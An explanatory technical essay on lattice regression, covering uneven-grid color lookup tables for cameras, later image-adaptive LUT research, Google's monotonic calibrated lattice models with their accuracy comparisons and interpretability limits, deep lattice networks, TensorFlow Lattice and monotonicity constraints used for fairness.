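Lin and colleagues used lattice regression to model how a camera converts raw sensor values into the colors of a finished photograph. An earlier model used radial basis functions, which require computing the distance from each color to several thousand control points. Lattice regression produces a lookup table, so converting a color doesn't require those calculations.

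They objected to evenly spaced nodes, which waste part of the table where the conversion is nearly flat and leave too few nodes where it is complicated. Their method moves the grid lines:

1. Fit an evenly spaced table to the training colors.
2. Measure the remaining errors, and add them up in 1,000 narrow bins along each of the three input axes.
3. Smooth the totals and blend them with a constant, so that regions with small errors keep some nodes.
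4. Place the grid lines so that each interval contains an equal share of the blended total.
5. Fit the node values again on the new grid.

A numerical search chooses the blend that gives the lowest error on the training colors. The nodes still form a rectangular grid, so finding the right cell takes only one small extra table per axis. Reading this grid is equivalent to rescaling each input with a piecewise-linear function and then reading an evenly spaced table.

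Lin and colleagues trained on about 10,000 colors for each camera and picture style. On one Nikon photograph, with 17 nodes per axis and colors on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.051 for the even grid, 0.013 for the uneven grid and 0.012 for radial basis functions. The radial basis functions took 24 seconds to convert the photograph, while each grid took less than one second. In all ten examples, from Nikon, Canon and Sony cameras, an uneven grid with 13 nodes per axis had a lower average error than an even grid with 24 nodes per axis, which has about six times as many nodes in total.

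The largest error was sometimes higher with the uneven grid. On another Nikon photograph, it rose from 0.216 to 0.268 when both grids had 17 nodes per axis. Fitting the largest uneven table also took about 120 seconds instead of 7, though an engineer needs to do this only once.

Uneven spacing may suit cameras especially well, and the gain for a printer could be much smaller. Lin and colleagues included the camera's tone curve in the table, and such curves usually rise steeply near black, where an even grid has few nodes. They also used the same penalty weights in every fit, so better-tuned weights might have helped the even grid.

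### Color tables in 2025 and 2026

Camera researchers later used lattice regression as a ready-made tool. *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction from RGB Images* (2020) uses it to fit a table that maps raw colors to finished ones for each test image. *NILUT* (2023) cites it as a way to build a table from scattered samples, then describes the field's move to deep learning.

Much of the recent research concerns image-adaptive tables, which change with each photograph. *Lightweight and Fast Real-time Image Enhancement* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a neural network uses a small copy of the photograph to predict a table, which is then applied to the full-size image by trilinear interpolation. In *LoopLUT* (2026), Ye, Ma and colleagues build several tables for different regions of a 4K image. *LoR-LUT* (2026) represents image-adaptive tables more compactly.

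These methods resemble lattice regression mainly in that they interpolate on a grid. *AdaInt* (2022) predicts the spacing of the grid's nodes as well as their values. The paper distinguishes its problem from that of lattice regression, which fits one known color change and applies the same table to every image.

Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, come closer to the 2009 method. Their table depends on the color of the light in the scene. They train it by comparing interpolated outputs with the correct colors and penalizing large changes between neighboring nodes. Because the outputs are device-independent colors, they can minimize Delta E 76 directly, whereas Garcia and Gupta had to minimize error in the printer's inputs. This objective is not linear least squares, so they minimize it by gradient descent. Their table has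 65 nodes per axis, or 274,625 in all, far more than Garcia and Gupta could solve for in 2009.

Rota and colleagues report average errors, measured with a newer color-difference formula, that are 4% to 20% lower than those of a neural network that converts each pixel separately. Their four baselines do not include lattice regression, and they do not cite Garcia and Gupta.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReTouchGS*, use almost the same calculation as in 2009 when editing the colors of three-dimensional scenes. To construct one consistent target for each scene, they fit a table with 17 nodes per axis to 540,000 before-and-after color pairs from 36 views. The fit is linear least squares on the trilinear weights, plus a penalty for changing any node's color. This is equivalent to the 2009 formula with a global bias of F(x) = x and no Laplacian penalty. A node with no samples in the cells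 around it therefore keeps its original color, even if all the colors nearby have changed. A Laplacian penalty would have spread the change to it. Xu and colleagues do not cite Garcia and Gupta either.

Xue, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026) replaced the grid in *GLUT*. They note that a fine grid takes too much memory when a device stores many tables, while a coarse one can't represent sharp changes. Their method uses overlapping regions of color space, each with its own simple color transformation, and learns where the regions should be. A user can then change one range of colors with little effect on the rest, which the designers in Gupta's 2008 work had wanted to do. Xue and colleagues found their method more accurate and efficient than existing neural color tables.

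For printers, *CPrefix* (2026) compresses finished ICC profiles rather than learning new ones from measured patches. The second step of the two-step method is also still used. *Implementation Note 2* (2026) fills a coarse table by evaluating a known function at the nodes. For a real printer, it recommends computing the values from an ICC profile. It identifies interpolation as the main source of error, but with a grid setting of 16 the average error is only 0.08% of full ink, so a better fit would help little.

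## From color tables to interpretable models

Gupta moved from the University of Washington to Google, and by 2015 her group there was fitting tables to problems unrelated to color. These problems included predicting whether two business listings describe the same business and scoring how well an advertisement matches a web search. The central paper from this period is *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, which Gupta and colleagues published in its final form in 2016.

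These problems have more inputs than color does. With nine inputs, a table with 17 nodes per axis would need about 119 billion nodes. The group instead gave most inputs only two nodes, one at each end of the range. They tried problems with 5 to 16 inputs. If all D inputs have two nodes, the table is a single cell with 2^D corners, which means 32 nodes for 5 inputs and 65,536 for 16.

The users also had a new requirement, a guarantee that the model would behave sensibly for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

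### A used car and four nodes

Gupta and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates the value of a used car. If everything else stays the same, driving the car farther should never raise the estimate, so the function should be monotonic in distance. A model fitted to a small, noisy set of examples can easily break this rule.

Suppose a table has two inputs, distance driven and condition, and stores these made-up values in thousands of dollars:

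| | Poor condition | Good condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest distance | 12 | 20 |
| Longest distance | 5 | 9 |

Let s be the car's fractional position between the shortest and longest distance, and t its position between poor and good condition. Bilinear interpolation gives

f = 12(1 − s)(1 − t) + 5s(1 − t) + 20(1 − s)t + 9st

The slope with respect to distance is −7(1 − t) − 11t. It is −7 for a car in poor condition, −11 for one in good condition, and a weighted average of the two for any other car, so it is always negative.

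Suppose a few odd sales push the 5 up to 13. The slope becomes (1 − t) − 11t, which is positive when t is below 1/12, so the estimate rises with distance only for cars in very poor condition. A test on typical cars might never reveal this fault, but comparing the 13 with the 12 above it reveals it immediately.

Gupta and colleagues prove a lemma showing that such comparisons are enough for any number of inputs. The function increases with input d everywhere in the cell if and only if, for every pair of nodes that differ only in input d, the node at the high end stores the larger value.

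The condition is necessary because all the interpolation weight at a node falls on that node, so the table returns exactly what it stores there. If the value at the high end of an edge is not larger, the function does not increase along that edge. To show that the condition is also sufficient, they group the nodes into pairs that differ only in input d. The two weights in a pair share every factor except the one for that input. If αₖ is the shared part, and θₖ and θₖ′ are the values at the low and high ends, then

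f(x) = Σ αₖ[(1 − x_d)θₖ + x_dθₖ′]

and the slope is Σ αₖ(θₖ′ − θₖ). The α's are non-negative and sum to one, so the slope is a weighted average of the differences along the edges. If all those differences are positive, so is the slope.

A cell has 2^(D−1) parallel edges for each input, so making the function monotonic in all D inputs takes D·2^(D−1) comparisons, which is 4 for two inputs and 524,288 for 16. Each comparison involves only two stored numbers. Making a decision tree monotonic may require comparing every pair of leaves, and for a general polynomial it requires finding out whether the derivative ever changes sign.

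To fit a monotonic table, the group added these comparisons as constraints to the 2009 objective, allowing equal values at neighboring nodes. The problem remains convex, so it has no false minima, but it no longer has a closed-form solution. The group solved it in many small steps, each based on a few training examples. When a step reaches a constraint, it continues along the boundary instead of crossing it. Training without the constraints is generally 10 to 1,000 times faster.

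The coarse grid also needed a new penalty. Second differences require three nodes in a row, so the earlier penalty on bending has no effect on a table with two nodes per axis. The group's torsion regularizer instead penalizes twisting by comparing the slopes on opposite sides of the cell. In the car table, it would pull the slopes of −7 and −11 toward each other. If opposite slopes are all equal, the function is linear and the inputs do not interact.

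### Calibrators

A table with only two nodes along each axis can only produce a straight line along that axis. In a model of car prices, for example, the first 10,000 kilometers would lower a car's value by as much as the last 10,000. Gupta and colleagues solve this with a calibrator for each input, a one-dimensional piecewise-linear function that rescales the input before it enters the table. The calibrator's bends are fixed at positions that give each segment an equal share of the training examples. The fitting procedure learns the heights at the bends together with the table's node values.

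In the business-matching model, the learned calibrator for the distance between two listings is shaped like a logarithm, so an extra 100 meters matters much more for listings that are close together. A calibrator can also turn categories into numbers. In the paper's illustration, the table has three nodes for country, and the calibrator places the United States at 0, Germany at 1 and Canada at 2. Great Britain is at 0.3, so for a British listing the model gives the American nodes 70% of the weight and the German nodes 30%.

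Calibrators can let a table use far fewer nodes. On the advertising task, a calibrated model with 57 parameters was 78.7% accurate. The best table without calibrators had four nodes per input and 1,024 parameters, and its accuracy of 78.4% was not significantly different. However, learning calibrators and node values together makes the problem non-convex, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

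Gupta and colleagues compare their calibrators to a 2007 classification method by Howard and Jebara. The one-dimensional tables in a printer profile are another natural comparison, though they don't make it. Both calibrators and these tables handle each channel separately, and a larger table handles the interactions. But the printer's one-dimensional tables come after the three-dimensional one, while calibrators come before the lattice. Lin and colleagues' uneven grid for cameras is a closer match, because it in effect rescales each input first. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) cites a handbook of digital color imaging for the practice of calibrating inputs, so the group knew of a precedent in color work.

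### Simplex interpolation

Ordinary multilinear interpolation uses every corner of the cell, which is 65,536 nodes for 16 inputs. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by using simplex interpolation, which Kasson and colleagues had proposed for color management in 1993. It uses only D + 1 nodes for D inputs and finds them by sorting the inputs.

Take the input x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.3). From largest to smallest, its coordinates are the first (0.8), the third (0.3) and the second (0.2). Start at the corner (0, 0, 0) and switch the coordinates to 1 in that order. The weights are the gaps between successive sorted values, starting from 1 and ending at 0:

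| Corner | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 |

The weights sum to one, and the average of the corners under these weights is the input itself. For example, the last three corners have a first coordinate of 1, and their weights add up to 0.8, the input's first coordinate. The method cuts the cube into six tetrahedra that share the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and interpolates within the one that contains the input.

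The same comparisons between nodes also guarantee monotonicity for simplex interpolation, because the function is linear inside each piece and its slope in any input is the difference between the values at the two ends of a single edge. With 20 inputs, simplex interpolation took 750 nanoseconds and multilinear interpolation about 12 milliseconds, roughly 15,000 times as long.

The pieces all run along one diagonal, so the function can bend more easily in some directions than in others. Gupta and colleagues recommend reversing inputs where necessary so that the output rises with every input. With that precaution, they found little difference in accuracy between the two schemes.

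### Accuracy against random forests

Gupta and colleagues mainly compared their tables with linear models and random forests. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is usually accurate but doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

| Task | Inputs | Training examples | Linear model | Random forest | Monotonic table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match business listings | 9 | 8,000 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
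| Match ads to searches | 5 | 235,996 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Decide whether to show a webpage element | 16 | 20,000 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The table was significantly more accurate than the random forest on the webpage task, but the two did not differ significantly on the advertising task. Linear models did badly on business listings because the inputs interact. Two pizzerias at one address may be different businesses if one replaced the other, and two Starbucks across the street from each other share a name but are different cafés.

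Removing the monotonicity constraints from the business-matching table lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, a small but significant drop. The constraints apparently kept the table from fitting noise. The monotonicity guarantee didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks, but the engineers had already said that they expected or wanted monotonic relationships. The only other monotonic model in the table above is linear, so the results don't show how the method compares with a flexible monotonic neural network.

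In a larger test on YouTube data, a model with 12 inputs and 531,441 nodes learned from up to 400 million pairs of videos to predict which video in a pair a viewer would prefer to watch next. The constraints made it about half a percentage point less accurate on recorded clicks. In live experiments, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement, though Gupta and colleagues don't give figures. They attribute the difference to the click data, which only included videos that the existing system had already ranked highly. An unconstrained table could improve its score on those videos by storing strange values elsewhere, but the live system had to rank all the videos.

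### Whether people can read the table

The group calls these tables interpretable partly because the parameter at each node is the model's output for one particular input. A person can look up any parameter and judge whether it is reasonable, or compare the old and new tables node by node to see what retraining changed. The weights of a neural network rarely have such a direct meaning.

But a node stores an output of the fitted function, which may differ from anything in the data. As in the x² example, fitting may leave an error at a node to reduce errors elsewhere. In a coarse table, most nodes involve some such compromise, and most also represent extreme combinations of inputs, such as a nearly new car that has been driven farther than any other. If the data contain no such cars, the stored value depends largely on the penalties, the constraints and the starting values.

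The other difficulty is size. The webpage model has 65,536 nodes, which would take a person about 18 hours to read at one per second.

Gupta and colleagues had expected both the calibrators and the node values to be interpretable, but after working with about 50 users on around a dozen problems, they reported that they were "half-right." Users often checked the calibrators, which helped them find unexpected behavior and faulty inputs. They seldom looked at the node values, which became less useful as the number of inputs grew. They preferred to study interactions with plots of two inputs at a time, and they compared models by looking at examples the models scored differently. These are the developers' own observations, not results from a controlled study, but they are more credible because they go against what the developers expected.

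Knowing the direction of each input's effect did help, and it doesn't require reading the table. Users felt they could better predict how a constrained model would behave, and some worried less about what it would do with unfamiliar inputs.

However, the guarantee gives only the direction of an effect, not its size. It also applies only when the other inputs stay fixed, but a car that has gone farther is usually older too. The constraints can also make individual nodes harder to interpret. If the data alone would give two nodes the values 12 and 13 in the wrong order, the constrained fit will typically store the same number at both. A reader can't tell whether distance really made no difference or the constraint changed the fit.

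### Ensembles and deep lattice networks

To handle more inputs, Canini and colleagues added up the outputs of many small tables, each using only a few of the inputs. They chose the groups of inputs by first fitting a 2 × 2 table to every pair and measuring how much it twisted, since inputs that interact strongly need to be in the same table. On a task with 54 inputs, their best model had 350 tables with six inputs each, and was about 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a random forest. A table with six inputs has only 64 nodes, but each input appears in about 39 tables on average, so no single table shows its full effect. If the tables share calibrators, they can be merged into a single large table with the same outputs. Separate calibrators for each table make merging impossible, but they were more accurate in one test (74.8% against 74.5%).

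Deep lattice networks stack several layers of calibrators and small tables. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) also includes layers that form weighted sums of the inputs, with non-negative weights for the monotonic ones. Every layer preserves monotonicity, so the whole network does too. On a standard task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the network was 86.08% accurate, against 85.87% for an ensemble of small tables, but it had about 40,500 parameters instead of 3,360. It also loses most of the original readability, because a node now corresponds to values of learned mixtures of many inputs rather than to a particular distance and condition.

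Once the nodes are unreadable, the main reason left to call the model interpretable is its monotonicity guarantee, which other models can also provide. The oldest approach is a neural network with non-negative weights. With the usual activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, such a network can fit only convex functions. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarizes a 2023 method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that removes this limit by changing the activation functions. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to verify that an ordinary deep network is monotonic by splitting it into two-layer blocks and checking each one, though a network can fail this check and still be monotonic as a whole. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) objects that tables scale poorly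 to many inputs and are structurally rigid. It proposes penalizing violations of monotonicity during training instead, which discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

Deep lattice networks are still used for some problems that require monotonicity. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them to forecast whole probability distributions. A cumulative distribution function gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value, so it can never decrease as the value increases.

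### TensorFlow Lattice and fairness rules

Google released these methods as TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source library whose documentation lists the 2009 paper among its sources. According to TensorFlow, users can also require diminishing returns or a single peak, or make one input control how much another matters. For example, a restaurant's average rating can count for more when it has more reviews. Development seems to have slowed. In October 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to July 2024. Google's *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* does not include Lattice among the related projects that will keep receiving updates and bug fixes.

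Monotonicity can also express a rule about fairness. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models on 19,064 examples to predict from grades and LSAT scores whether law students would pass the bar exam. For students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network gave a higher score to those with a 2.7 grade average than to those with a 3.5. A model with monotonicity constraints on both inputs can't do this, and its accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the network. That model added up a separate function of each input, so it didn't need a multidimensional table.

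Such a rule protects individuals who differ in only one respect, but it doesn't guarantee equal averages between groups. Suppose a funding model never scores a poorer school below a richer one in the same state. If most of the poorer schools are in states where scores are low, their average score nationally can still be lower than that of the richer schools.
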